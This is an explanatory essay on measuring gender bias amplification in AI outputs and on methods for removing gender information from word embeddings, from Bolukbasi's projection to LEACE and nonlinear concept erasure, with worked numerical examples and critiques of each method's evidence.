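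Each label in that example is reasonable, since "woman" is the best guess for each blurred cook. The exaggeration appears only in the total. *Men Also Like Shopping* therefore proposes constraining the overall proportions across the whole set of predictions.

An image generator could show women and men in any proportion because, unlike a labelling system, it has no particular person to identify correctly. But developers want each picture to fit its prompt closely. If a woman fits "nurse" slightly better than a man does, optimising each picture separately will favour women every time. This may be why the six generators that Vandewiele and colleagues tested in 2025 showed no male nurses.

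*The Digital Mirror* (Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala, 2026) audits pictures made in 2024, so it describes an older generation of systems. The researchers asked DALL·E 3 (through ChatGPT) and Ideogram for four pictures of each of 85 occupations, and grouped the occupations by the share of their Finnish workers who are women. After discarding unusable pictures, they had 602.

| Women in the Finnish workforce | Women in Ideogram's pictures | Women in DALL·E 3's pictures |
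|---|---|---|
| Over 90 per cent | 98.3 per cent | 46.8 per cent |
| 60 to 90 per cent | 64.8 per cent | 8.9 per cent |
| 40 to 60 per cent | 48.4 per cent | 3.2 per cent |
| 10 to 40 per cent | 34.8 per cent | 0.0 per cent |
| Under 10 per cent | 7.6 per cent | 1.8 per cent |

DALL·E 3 showed far too few women at every level, although OpenAI had said that it reduced harmful bias in this version. It therefore didn't follow the S-shaped pattern, in which mostly female jobs become even more female. Leppälampi and colleagues review a study in which Sun and colleagues examined more than 15,000 pictures and found that the earlier DALL·E 2 did exaggerate in both directions. They also cite Bianchi and colleagues, who found that Stable Diffusion amplified stereotypes in some cases even after attempts to prevent it.

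The two generators' results may have differed because Ideogram made four pictures from each prompt, while DALL·E 3 made only one per request. A system that makes several pictures at once can include both men and women across the set, which isn't possible in a single picture of one person. The audit can't confirm this explanation, because the systems also differed in their training and in many other ways.

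Ideogram's figures fall within the real range in all five groups, and Leppälampi and colleagues conclude that its gender balance reflects real life. But each figure is an average over many jobs, with at most four pictures per job. If Ideogram had shown only women in half of the balanced occupations and only men in the other half, the average would still have been about 50 per cent. Ideogram could therefore still exaggerate the gender balance of individual jobs, even though the result rules out a general skew towards men.

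Counting women also misses differences in how a generator portrays women and men. About three-quarters of the women in Ideogram's pictures were smiling, compared with a third of the men, and 19 per cent of the women had wrinkles or grey hair, compared with 45 per cent of the men. Labour statistics don't record how often dental therapists smile, so the statistical target can't determine what these figures should be.

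### Exaggerated compared with what?

Researchers disagree about how to measure amplification, and some of their measures give opposite results for the same output. For example, when translating sentences about a group of occupations that are each 60 per cent men, one translator might always use "he", another might use "he" at random 60 per cent of the time, and a third might offer both versions.

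| Translator | Share of "she", compared with the workforce (Prates and colleagues) | Bias score (Farkas and Németh) | Unsupported choice of gender (Johnson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "he" | 40 points too low | 0 | Every time |
| "He" 60 per cent of the time | Correct | 0.2 on average | Every time |
| Both versions | 10 points too high | No score, since there is no single pronoun | Never |

Farkas and Németh argue that it is unfair to compare a translator that must give one answer with a percentage that it can't reproduce. They compare it with the best possible single-answer translator, using the formula

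bias = (translator's error − lowest possible error) ÷ lowest possible error.

In a job that is 60 per cent men, saying "he" misrepresents the 40 per cent who are women, so the error is 40. This is the lowest possible error, so the bias is zero. Saying "she" gives an error of 60 and a bias of (60 − 40) ÷ 40, or 0.5.

This is a sensible way to find avoidable translation mistakes. But Farkas and Németh define machine bias as amplifying the existing gender divide between occupations, and their ideal translator amplifies that divide as much as possible. A reader of many translations would find no women in any of these jobs, and the score would still be zero. A test for amplification has to include the total share.

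Johnson counts a translation as biased if it adds a gender that the source text doesn't specify. This measure doesn't include workforce statistics, so it can't distinguish a translator that always uses "he" from one that matches those statistics.

Researchers also dispute whether an image generator's exaggeration comes from the model or its training data. The answer depends on which training pictures the researcher counts, because captions and prompts describe people differently. Suppose a generator learns from 1,000 pictures of nurses, 800 of them women. Of the 200 men, 150 are captioned "male nurse", while 20 of the women are captioned "female nurse". Women make up 94 per cent of the remaining 830 pictures, which are captioned just "nurse".

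If a user then asks for "a nurse" and the generator shows women 94 per cent of the time, it has exactly reproduced the pictures whose captions match the prompt, even though it seems to have added 14 points to the 80 per cent in its training data. A fair test of whether the model itself amplifies the imbalance should therefore compare its output with training pictures whose captions resemble the prompt. If the captions explain the gap, improving them might help more than changing the model. Either way, the user sees a larger share of women than there is in the full set of pictures or the American nursing workforce.

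None of these disputes settles whether the right target is the real share or an even split. If a job is 60 per cent men and a system shows only men, the output is 40 points from the real share and 50 from parity. Reducing men's share of the output from 100 to 60 per cent brings it closer to both targets, which conflict only between 60 and 50 per cent. For American nurses the targets conflict over a wider range, from 87 per cent women down to 50, but a generator that shows no men still misses both.

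Saying that a model "only reflects reality" doesn't justify an amplified output, because the output doesn't match reality. Evidence of amplification doesn't favour parity over the statistical target either, since supporters of both would object to it. A general skew towards men is even less useful for choosing a target, because it can bring outputs close to one by accident. It put DALL·E 3 within four points of parity in jobs where over 90 per cent of workers are women, and it made Basque housekeepers mostly masculine, in line with the compensatory target.

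## Removing the gender direction from word embeddings

One way to correct a gender association is to edit the word vectors before any other system uses them. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) introduced the best-known method, which finds the direction in which female words differ from male ones and deletes that component from every word that ought to be neutral. Researchers have since tried the same operation on the vectors inside chatbots, which don't rely on ready-made tables of word vectors.

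### How they found the associations

Bolukbasi and colleagues used existing word vectors trained on Google News. They scaled each vector to length 1 and kept 26,377 common words and phrases. Differences between vectors often correspond to relations between words. The difference between "man" and "woman" is roughly the same as the difference between "king" and "queen", so a program can solve "man is to king as woman is to what?" by computing king − man + woman and finding the nearest word. With "computer programmer" in place of "king", the program returned "homemaker".

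A person has to choose the words for such a puzzle, and may choose ones likely to give an embarrassing answer. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore also had a program generate pairs of words, using the score

score(x, y) = cos(she − he, x − y) if x and y are at most 1 apart, and 0 otherwise.

The cosine is high when x differs from y in the same direction as "she" differs from "he". The distance limit keeps the two words related in meaning. High-scoring pairs included queen and king, but also sewing and carpentry, nurse and surgeon, and cupcakes and pizzas. Ten American crowd workers judged each of the top 150 pairs, and a majority saw a gender stereotype in 29 of them, or 19 per cent. These were the most gendered pairs the program could find, so the percentage doesn't describe the whole vocabulary.

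They also measured how far each occupation word leaned towards "she" or "he", without using analogies. "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" leaned most towards "she", and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" most towards "he". These measurements had a rank correlation of 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped the jobs are.

### A flaw in the analogy test

The homemaker example is weaker evidence than it looks. *Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) points out that standard analogy software never returns a word from the question. If the question is "man is to doctor as woman is to what?", the program can't return "doctor", although that is arguably the unbiased answer. The paper found that without this restriction, the same Google News vectors returned "computer programmer" instead of "homemaker".

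However, this doesn't show that the vectors are unbiased. Without the ban, accuracy on a standard set of analogies fell from 74 to 21 per cent, mostly because the program repeated a word from the question, as in "man is to king as woman is to king". *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) explains that adding the difference between two paired words to a third word usually leaves the result closest to that third word. The program would therefore probably complete "man is to doctor as woman is to" with "doctor", whether or not "doctor" was associated with men.

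The pair generator can't pair a word with itself either, because the difference between a word and itself has no direction. Its results depend on its settings. Nissim and colleagues used its formula to find the female counterpart of "doctor" and got "midwife" with the original settings, "nurse" with a slightly tighter distance limit, "doctors" with a tighter one still, and "gynecologist" with a larger vocabulary. They don't doubt that embeddings contain human biases. The occupation scores are better evidence of those biases, since they don't require the program to produce a second word.

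### The algorithm

The method starts from ten pairs of words, such as she and he, mother and father, and Mary and John. Subtracting one vector in each pair from the other gives ten differences, d₁ to d₁₀. These aren't parallel, partly because words have several senses ("man" is also a verb). The gender direction g is the vector of length 1 that maximises

(d₁ · g)² + (d₂ · g)² + … + (d₁₀ · g)².

The dot in d · g means multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding the results, which measures how far d extends along g. Statisticians call g the first principal component of the differences.

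A single direction captures much, but not all, of what the pairs have in common. Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, found that the first component accounted for about 48 per cent of the variation. Removing it reduced neutral words' lean along the gender direction almost to zero in three embeddings. Removing more components barely reduced the lean further but increasingly changed which words were neighbours.

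Someone then lists the words that should keep their gender, such as "mother" and "king". The method treats every other word as neutral, including "nurse". It removes the gender component of each neutral word w and rescales the result to length 1, a step called neutralising:

new w = (w − (w · g)g) ÷ length of (w − (w · g)g).

Suppose word vectors have only three numbers and the gender direction is the first axis, with positive values meaning female. "Nurse" is at (0.6, 0.8, 0). Its gender component is 0.6, and subtracting it leaves (0, 0.8, 0). That vector has length 0.8, so dividing it by 0.8 restores the original length of 1 and gives (0, 1, 0).

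Neutralising "nurse" can still leave it closer to one word in a gender pair than to the other, because the two may differ in ways besides gender. Suppose "grandmother" is at (0.28, 0.96, 0) and "grandfather" at (−0.77, 0.64, 0). The neutralised "nurse" has a cosine similarity of 0.96 to "grandmother" but only 0.64 to "grandfather".

The next step, equalising, replaces the non-gender parts of the two words with their average, v, and gives the words opposite gender components:

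new pair = v ± √(1 − length of v squared) × g.

Here v is (0, 0.8, 0), so the gender components must be 0.6 and −0.6 for the vectors to have length 1. "Grandmother" moves to (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "grandfather" to (−0.6, 0.8, 0), and "nurse" now has a similarity of 0.8 to both. In the real vectors, "babysit" was much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", and Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to correct differences like this.

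Equalising also erases some real differences in meaning. People speak of "grandfathering" a regulation but never of "grandmothering" one. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore offer a softer version, which multiplies all the vectors by one matrix T, chosen to minimise

‖(TW)ᵀ(TW) − WᵀW‖² + λ‖(TN)ᵀ(TB)‖².

W contains the vectors for all words, N contains the vectors for neutral words, and B is the gender direction. The first term adds up the squared changes in similarity between words, and the second adds up the squared gender components that remain in neutral words. λ sets the balance between the two terms, and a very large λ has the same effect as neutralising.

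In an earlier test of this approach, *Quantifying and Reducing Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2016), the same researchers fitted the matrix using 350 stereotyped words and tried it on 88 others. The variance of the 88 words along the line from "he" to "she" fell from 0.02 to 0.001, while that of unrelated words hardly changed. A later variant, *Visualization for interactively adjusting the de-bias effect of word embedding* (2025), lets users choose how strongly to correct each group of words.

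### Direct and indirect bias

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of bias. Direct bias is a link between a neutral word and one gender, which they measure as

direct bias = average of |cos(w, g)|ᶜ over all neutral words w.

The exponent c controls how strict the measure is. When c is 1, the measure is the average size of the gender component, which was 0.08 for 327 occupation words. As c approaches 0, a tiny component counts almost as much as a large one. The paper suggests this might suit a task like college admissions, where even a slight preference would be unacceptable.

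Indirect bias is a link between two neutral words that comes from the gender they share. Its measure is the share of their similarity that disappears when the gender component does:

indirect bias = (similarity before − similarity after) ÷ similarity before.

Suppose "softball" is at (0.6, 0.48, 0.64) and "nurse" at (0.6, 0.8, 0) again. Their similarity is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.48, or 0.744. After neutralising, "softball" is at (0, 0.6, 0.8) and "nurse" at (0, 1, 0), so their similarity is 0.6. The indirect bias is the drop in similarity divided by the original similarity, 0.144 ÷ 0.744, or about 19 per cent.

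Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked occupations in the real vectors along the line from "football" to "softball". The five closest to the softball end were pitcher, bookkeeper, receptionist, registered nurse and waitress. By their measure, gender accounted for 67 per cent of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball", but for almost none of the similarity between "pitcher" and "softball", since pitcher is a softball position. After they neutralised and equalised the vectors, the top five were pitcher, infielder, major leaguer, bookkeeper and investigator.

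"Bookkeeper" remained in fourth place, and it is hard to think of a reason other than gender. The measure of indirect bias can't detect any remaining bias, because it equals zero for any two neutralised words. Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent standard for indirect bias and call their result only promising. Later tests, starting with *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), found that words that originally leaned toward the same gender still cluster together.

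### What the correction changed

After the embedding was neutralised and equalised, the crowd workers judged 9 of the new top 150 pairs, or 6 per cent, to be stereotyped, compared with 19 per cent before. The answer to "he is to doctor as she is to what?" changed from "nurse" to "physician", while appropriate pairs such as ovarian cancer and prostate cancer remained. The soft version reduced stereotypes less.

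The edited vectors performed about as well as the originals on general tests. On two tests of whether words that people consider related have similar vectors, the scores changed from 62.3 to 62.4 and from 54.5 to 54.1. The score for solving analogies stayed at 57.0. Such small changes are unsurprising, since the method removes one direction out of 300 and these tests mostly measure things other than gender.

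Part of the fall in stereotyped pairs follows from the arithmetic, because two neutralised words can't differ along the gender direction. A pair like "nurse" and "surgeon" now scores zero. All nine of the remaining stereotyped pairs include a word that was on the list of exceptions, such as "hostess" (paired with "bartender") or "maid" (paired with "housekeeper"). The new top 150 also included "elephant" and "lion", because "lion" was on the list and "elephant" wasn't. The result shows that the method worked as designed, but it provides little evidence about whether systems that use the vectors treat women and men more equally.

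### Who decides which words are neutral?

To make the list of exceptions, Bolukbasi and colleagues searched dictionary definitions for words like "female" and "husband", then went through the results by hand. They left doubtful words off the list and so treated those words as neutral. The final list has 218 words, including "housewife", "handyman", "diva" and "feminism", but not "nurse" or "midwife". They describe the choice of words as subjective and say that it should ideally depend on the application.

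The list doesn't include "pregnant", so the method removes that word's gender component too. *OSCaR* (2020) objects that such methods weaken valid links, like those between "pregnant" and "female" or "mother". A program that works out whom a pronoun refers to may need those links.

The full embedding has 3 million words and phrases, too many to check by hand, so Bolukbasi and colleagues trained a classifier to extend the list to 6,449. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, found that the longer list wrongly includes terms like "wolf cub". When they used it to correct vectors trained on Wikipedia, 80 per cent of strongly gendered analogies that were stereotyped remained, but only 16.5 per cent of those that were appropriate did. When they chose the words by their own rule, 36.7 per cent of the stereotyped analogies and 94.9 per cent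 of the appropriate ones remained. Both runs used the same projection, so the difference came entirely from the choice of words.

### How the method builds in parity

Even if the list were perfect, someone would still have to decide what gender association a neutral word should have. Bolukbasi and colleagues state as a goal that words like "nurse" should be equally distant from "he" and "she". They also use this parity target in their measure of direct bias. An embedding scores zero if it places occupations such as nurse and carpenter exactly halfway between the genders, so one whose occupation scores matched the labour statistics perfectly would count as biased.

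Embeddings like the Google News one implicitly compress a large table of how strongly each word is associated with every other word in the training text. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, removing the gender component from these embeddings gives the same vectors as training on a text in which each word is associated equally strongly with "male" and "female". In such a text, for example, writers would link nurses with men as strongly as with women.

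The guarantee holds only if the vectors reproduce the table without error and keep their original lengths, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues rescale them. The method must also remove every direction in which the chosen pairs differ. Even then, the guarantee covers only those pairs, so a word that is balanced between "man" and "woman" could still lean towards "policewoman" rather than "policeman".

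A developer could use the same geometry to set the gender component of "nurse" to match women's share of the job, instead of deleting it to reach parity, and do the same for other occupations. This would take more work, because it needs a figure for each job and a way to convert percentages into vector components. Parity may appeal partly because it needs no labour statistics.

### The authors' defence

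Bolukbasi and colleagues argue that correcting embeddings could slightly reduce bias in society, and that software should at least not amplify that bias. They are answering the objection that embeddings merely reflect society, so people should correct society instead.

Their main example is a search for computer science doctoral students at one university, whose web pages are nearly identical except for the names. If the vectors put male names closer to computing terms, a search engine that used them could rank John's page above Mary's. In a World Economic Forum article (2016), they add that this could worsen the real imbalance by pushing the few female programmers further down the results. This is a strong case for neutrality because it is already clear from both pages that the person is a computer science student, so the share of women in the field is irrelevant to which page fits the search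 better.

They also concede that the link between "computer programmer" and "he" could capture "useful statistics" in some applications, where people could use the original vectors. But because of the risk of amplification and discrimination, they recommend that developers "err on the side of neutrality" and use the corrected vectors as much as possible.

That advice is reasonable for a general-purpose embedding, since its publishers can't know who will use it to rank job applicants. But the risk of amplification justifies only a smaller correction. Ethayarajh and colleagues estimated the gender association of "nurse" at −0.190 in Wikipedia's text and −1.047 in vectors trained on it, where negative values are female. Randomly chosen words showed no such increase on average. Bringing "nurse" back to −0.190 would undo the amplification and still leave a female association.

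### Storing gender in one removable number

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018) object in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings* that deleting gender information makes the vectors less useful in fields like medicine and social science, which sometimes need it. Their alternative, GN-GloVe, keeps the information but confines it to one number in each vector. Training aims to fit the text as usual, push male and female words towards opposite extremes of the reserved number, and keep neutral words free of gender in all the other numbers. A user can then keep or drop the reserved number, depending on the task.

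The separation is incomplete, as the average gender component of occupation words was 0.080 in ordinary vectors, 0.052 in GN-GloVe and 0.019 with Bolukbasi and colleagues' method. But GN-GloVe was better for distinguishing gender definitions from stereotypes. In a test of which word pair was most like "he" and "she", with options such as waiter and waitress or doctor and nurse, GN-GloVe vectors led to the pair that differs by definition 97.7 per cent of the time, against 84.1 per cent with the older method.

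Zhao and colleagues also tested the vectors in a program that works out whom a pronoun refers to. With ordinary vectors, its accuracy score was 30.2 points higher when the pronoun fitted the stereotype of the job than when it didn't. The older method reduced this gap the most, to 15.7 points, about half its original size. GN-GloVe reduced it to 20.5 points, or 16.1 after dropping the reserved number. Some of the remaining gap may come from the program itself, which could have learned gender associations from its training text.

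## Whether debiasing removes the association or hides it

After neutralising, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he". But it is still close to words like "receptionist" and "caregiver", so a program can often predict which gender "nurse" was originally closer to. Newer methods remove much more than one direction. Whether they succeed depends on how "removed" is defined, and meeting the strictest definition also means removing true information about who does which job.

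### What survives without the gender direction

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg argue that debiasing methods of this kind mostly hide gender associations. In their view, the gender direction measures a word's gender association but doesn't determine it. The position of "nurse" in an embedding depends on its relations to thousands of other words, many of which also lean female. Deleting its component along the gender direction leaves most of those relations unchanged.

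Gonen and Goldberg tested whether debiasing removes gender associations by comparing two kinds of debiased word vectors with ordinary vectors trained on the same text. The debiased vectors were Bolukbasi and colleagues' neutralised and equalised vectors and GN-GloVe, which is designed to confine gender to one number in each vector. They set aside words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother", and labelled the others male or female by their lean in the ordinary vectors. Then they checked how well a program could recover these labels from the debiased vectors.

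In the clustering test, an algorithm sorted the 500 most male and 500 most female words into two groups without seeing the labels. In the classifier test, a program learned from 1,000 labelled words and predicted the gender of 4,000 others. Guessing would be right about half the time in both tests. Gonen and Goldberg also counted the male-labelled words among each word's nearest neighbours and correlated this count with the word's original gender bias.

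| Test | Ordinary vectors | Neutralised and equalised | Ordinary vectors (GloVe) | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match gender | 99.9 per cent | 92.5 per cent | 100 per cent | 85.6 per cent |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.25 per cent | 88.88 per cent | 98.65 per cent | 96.53 per cent |
| Correlation with neighbours, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Correlation with neighbours, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

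GN-GloVe did more to break up the clusters but barely hindered the classifier.

Finally, Gonen and Goldberg repeated three association tests from Caliskan-Islam and colleagues, which check whether male and female first names lie closer to different topics. The topic pairs were career and family, mathematics and the arts, and science and the arts. A p-value here is the probability that randomly regrouping the words would give an association at least as strong. The p-values were 0, 0.00016 and 0.0467 for the neutralised vectors, and 0.000077, 0.00031 and 0.0064 for GN-GloVe. All are below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the associations survived. But p-values don't measure how strong an association is, and Gonen and Goldberg report none for the ordinary vectors, so these tests can't show how much debiasing weakened the associations.

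### Why removing one direction changes so little

Three vectors of three numbers each can reproduce the effect. The first number represents gender. "Nurse" is again (0.6, 0.8, 0), "receptionist" is (0.6, 0.64, 0.48), and "engineer" is (−0.6, 0, 0.8). Neutralising turns them into (0, 1, 0), (0, 0.8, 0.6) and (0, 0, 1).

| Pair | Similarity before | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse and receptionist | 0.872 | 0.8 |
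| Nurse and engineer | −0.36 | 0 |
| Receptionist and engineer | 0.024 | 0.6 |

After debiasing, "nurse", "engineer" and "receptionist" no longer lean towards either gender. But suppose a classifier has learned only that "nurse" used to lean female and "engineer" male. "Receptionist" is more similar to "nurse" (0.8) than to "engineer" (0.6), so the classifier correctly labels it as a word that used to lean female.

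In real embeddings most similarities change much less than this. If two words have a similarity of s and gender components of a and b, neutralising changes their similarity to

new similarity = (s − ab) ÷ √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

Occupations in the Google News vectors have an average gender component of 0.08. If two words with that component have a similarity of 0.5, neutralising them reduces it to 0.497. A clustering algorithm that relies on such similarities will therefore give nearly the same groups as before.

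### Four meanings of "removed"

Some of the disagreement about debiasing comes from the word "removed", which can mean any of these:

- The vector has no component along the gender direction.
- No linear classifier can recover gender from the vectors. A linear classifier multiplies each number in a vector by a fixed weight and decides by the total.
- No classifier of any kind can recover gender.
- Gender has no effect on the decisions that a later system makes using the vectors.

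Gonen and Goldberg acknowledge that neutralising meets the gender-direction standard perfectly, but their experiments show that it fails the any-classifier standard. They don't test any later decisions, but they expect a program that screens CVs to learn from implicitly gendered words to prefer men, even if it never sees "he" or "she".

### Blocking every linear classifier

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) set out to prevent any linear classifier from predicting gender. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear classifier to predict gender, deletes the directions it uses, and repeats the process on what is left. Each round keeps only the classifier's nullspace, which consists of the directions that make no difference to its prediction.

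After 35 rounds of removing learned gender directions from GloVe word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-leaning from female-leaning words had fallen from 100 to 49.3 per cent. The two clusters no longer matched gender, and the three associations with first names were no longer significant. Learning the directions from data also worked better than choosing them by hand, evidently because text carries many clues to gender that people wouldn't think to list. Ten rounds brought the accuracy down to 54.4 per cent, while deleting the differences between Bolukbasi and colleagues' ten word pairs left it at 80.7 per cent.

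A small neural network, which isn't limited to weighted totals, still recovered gender with 85 per cent accuracy after the 35 rounds. The type of nonlinear classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used did no better than chance on the same vectors, so someone who tried only that classifier would have wrongly concluded that gender was gone.

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, later got similar protection against linear classifiers from a single well-chosen projection instead of 35 rounds, and it changed the neighbours of unrelated words less. The 35 rounds did better on the association tests, though, so blocking linear classifiers doesn't automatically remove the associations those tests measure.

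Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that debiasing gives complete protection against linear classifiers if, and only if, the average vector is the same for both genders. A linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average vector, so when the two averages match, no choice of weights gives a lower expected error than ignoring the vectors, on any of the usual (convex) measures of error. Their method, also called LEACE, makes the smallest change to the vectors that makes the averages equal. The guarantee applies to the data used to fit the method and may not hold for new data.

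Gender can still be detectable when female-leaning and male-leaning words have the same average position. Suppose half of the female-leaning words are at −1 on a line, the other half are at 1, and all the male-leaning words are at 0. Both groups average 0, so a linear classifier trained in the usual way learns nothing from a word's position. But a rule that labels words far from 0 as female-leaning is right every time.

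### Blocking every classifier

Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can prevent every possible classifier from detecting gender without damaging the vectors, unless its designers know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the vectors could contain information about gender that is as hard to decode as an encrypted message.

Researchers have nevertheless come close to removing the association. One approach is adversarial debiasing, which trains an embedding alongside a second network that tries to predict gender, and penalises the embedding when the second network succeeds. Gonen and Goldberg expected this method, too, to hide gender rather than remove it, but didn't test it. Kenna (2021) tested it in *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings* and found that clusters matched gender 66 per cent of the time, compared with 88.9 per cent after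 neutralising. But the embedding had only 1,312 words, all from Kafka's *Metamorphosis*, so the result is weak evidence about embeddings of normal size.

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, reduced the accuracy of predicting gender from GloVe vectors to near chance. Other recent tests use short online biographies, each labeled with a gender and one of 28 professions. They try to make gender unpredictable from a language model's vector for each biography while keeping the profession predictable. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, found that after the best earlier methods, gender could still be predicted with accuracy 8 to 14 percentage points above chance. Their method, Obliviator, lowered that accuracy to about chance by gradually reducing a measure of statistical dependence that also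 detects nonlinear patterns.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) describes a method that removes gender while losing less of the other information than Obliviator does. It trains one network to produce a gender-free version of each vector and another to rebuild the original from that version plus the gender label. If the second network succeeds, the gender-free version must still contain everything else. On vectors from the language model BERT, classifiers then predicted gender correctly about 56 per cent of the time, roughly chance, and profession 74 per cent of the time. When Obliviator reduced gender accuracy to the same level, profession accuracy was 56 to 61 per cent.

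Simai and colleagues prove that their method would work perfectly under ideal conditions, one of which is that gender is statistically independent of everything the method should preserve. Profession does not meet this condition because women and men tend to do different jobs.

Removing gender completely from the vectors can make a system worse at recognising women in a mostly female job. Suppose a set of biographies covers 100 women, 20 of them nurses, and 100 men, 2 of them nurses. If the vectors contain no trace of gender, any classifier that uses them must label women and men as nurses at the same rate. If it labels 11 people in each group, it misses at least 9 of the 20 female nurses, though it can find both male nurses, and it wrongly labels at least 9 men. Labelling more people or fewer also produces at least 18 errors, so accuracy can't exceed 91 per cent, even if every original biography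 states the person's job.

Akbari and colleagues found that erasing gender information reduced accuracy less in more capable language models. They suggest that the loss may reflect how a model mixes gender with profession rather than a real-world link between the two. That may explain part of the loss, but better models can't remove the part that arises because men and women are unevenly spread across professions.

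### Whether later decisions change

Belrose and colleagues also tested decisions, by applying LEACE to BERT's vectors for the biographies. For each profession, they compared the shares of women and men whom a classifier correctly identified as belonging to it, then combined the differences into a single gap. LEACE reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy at predicting professions fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent.

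They then refitted the profession classifier on the edited vectors. Accuracy rose to 78.1 per cent, but the gap rose to 0.158, which undid about two-thirds of the improvement. This is close to what Gonen and Goldberg predicted for CV screening. A new classifier trained on debiased vectors can learn to treat women and men differently again, even when no linear classifier can recover gender across the whole dataset.

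*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why gender can persist in a case like this. In the example with 200 people, suppose a linear score for "nurse" averages *a* among nurses and *b* among everyone else, regardless of gender. The average is then 0.2*a* + 0.8*b* for women and 0.02*a* + 0.98*b* for men. LEACE makes these two averages equal, which is possible only if *a* equals *b*, and then the score can't distinguish nurses from anyone else. So after LEACE, any linear score that still identifies nurses must differ on average between female and male nurses, or between women and men who aren't nurses.

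Experiments by He and colleagues used face photographs and chest X-rays, not jobs. The X-ray task was to detect a collapsed lung while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for it. After LEACE, an attacker using the edited vectors was worse at finding tubes across all patients than someone who knew only the diagnosis. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the vectors still revealed information about who had a tube, which a developer who checked only the overall figure would have missed.

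Ravfogel and colleagues had anticipated the problem and, for the biographies, trained the classifier in each round on a single profession. With BERT's vectors, this cut the gap between women and men from 0.184 to 0.095. Accuracy in predicting profession fell from 80.9 to 75.2 per cent, a larger drop than with LEACE.

A correction can still help when gender information remains hidden in the vectors, because a later system may not use that information. Zhao and colleagues tested neutralised vectors in a program that works out whom a pronoun refers to, and the gap in its performance between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences roughly halved. Neutralising changes how close the vectors for job words are to those for pronouns, and the program relies directly on that closeness.

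### Whether embedding scores predict harm

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether an embedding's association score predicts how a finished system treats women and men. They made many versions of the same embeddings, some with weaker gender associations and some with stronger ones. They then used each version to train models that resolve pronouns or detect hate speech, producing hundreds of models in total.

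They found no relationship that held across tasks, languages and types of embedding. In pronoun resolution, the correlation was moderate with word2vec embeddings and absent with fastText embeddings. The hate-speech programs were even less predictable. Before any adjustment, the one using fastText was 10 points more precise on abuse aimed at men than on abuse aimed at women, while the one using word2vec was 4 points less precise, though both had learned from English tweets.

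The choice of words explains part of this. The association scores compared topics such as mathematics and the arts, but the pronoun test was about jobs. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the experiment with 45 embeddings and measured associations for the jobs in the pronoun test. The correlations rose to between 0.83 and 0.91, compared with −0.22 to 0.11 for the old word lists. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) likewise found that a strong correlation in language models disappeared when the internal measure used a different dataset from the application.

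An embedding score can be informative if it covers the same words as the application and the application depends on them directly. For hate speech, matching the words didn't help much, and the correlations for gender ranged from −0.14 to 0.33. Katô and Miyao suggest this is because a hateful word doesn't always make a tweet hateful, so the program has to use more than individual words.

Even for pronouns, an embedding's association score can't replace testing the system that uses it. A system using an embedding that scored zero still showed a gap of about 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. Some of that gap may again come from the system's own training text.

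### Hidden bias or ordinary meaning?

Some of the similarity between words that survives debiasing has nothing to do with gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues give the example of "mathematician" and "geometry", which are both associated with men but would be close anyway because their meanings are related. They wanted to preserve such links, so the mathematical words that still cluster after debiasing are partly a success by their standard.

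Gonen and Goldberg's tests can't show whether the words still cluster by gender or only by topic. The most male words in their clustering test included "rookie", "training camp" and "journeyman", and the most female included "bra", "petite" and "breastfeeding". An algorithm with no information about gender could still sort many of these words by topic, with sport in one group and clothes and babies in the other. The female list also included "mums", and a method that removed all trace of gender from that word would have removed its meaning.

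The neighbour test has the same problem. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that the test will count "chemist" as male as long as the word stays near other scientific words that used to lean male. To pass, an embedding would have to move "chemist" away from other sciences. This may be why the correlation between professions' original gender lean and that of their neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734 after 35 rounds of their method, although a linear classifier could no longer recover gender.

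The tests with first names are better evidence of hidden bias. After neutralising, female names still lay closer to family words and male names to career words. This is hard to explain by ordinary meaning, because a name like "Amy" shares no meaning with a word like "wedding". Names also carry information about age and class, but Gonen and Goldberg's lists contain similarly common names for both genders, such as Lisa and Steve.

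A better test would compare a debiased embedding with one trained on text in which every occupation appears equally often with women and men. If a classifier recovers the old gender labels equally well from both, it is probably using topic. If it does better on the debiased embedding, the difference is gender information the method failed to remove. Gonen and Goldberg reported 88.88 per cent accuracy without such a baseline, so their result shows that gender is recoverable but not how much of the remaining structure is bias.

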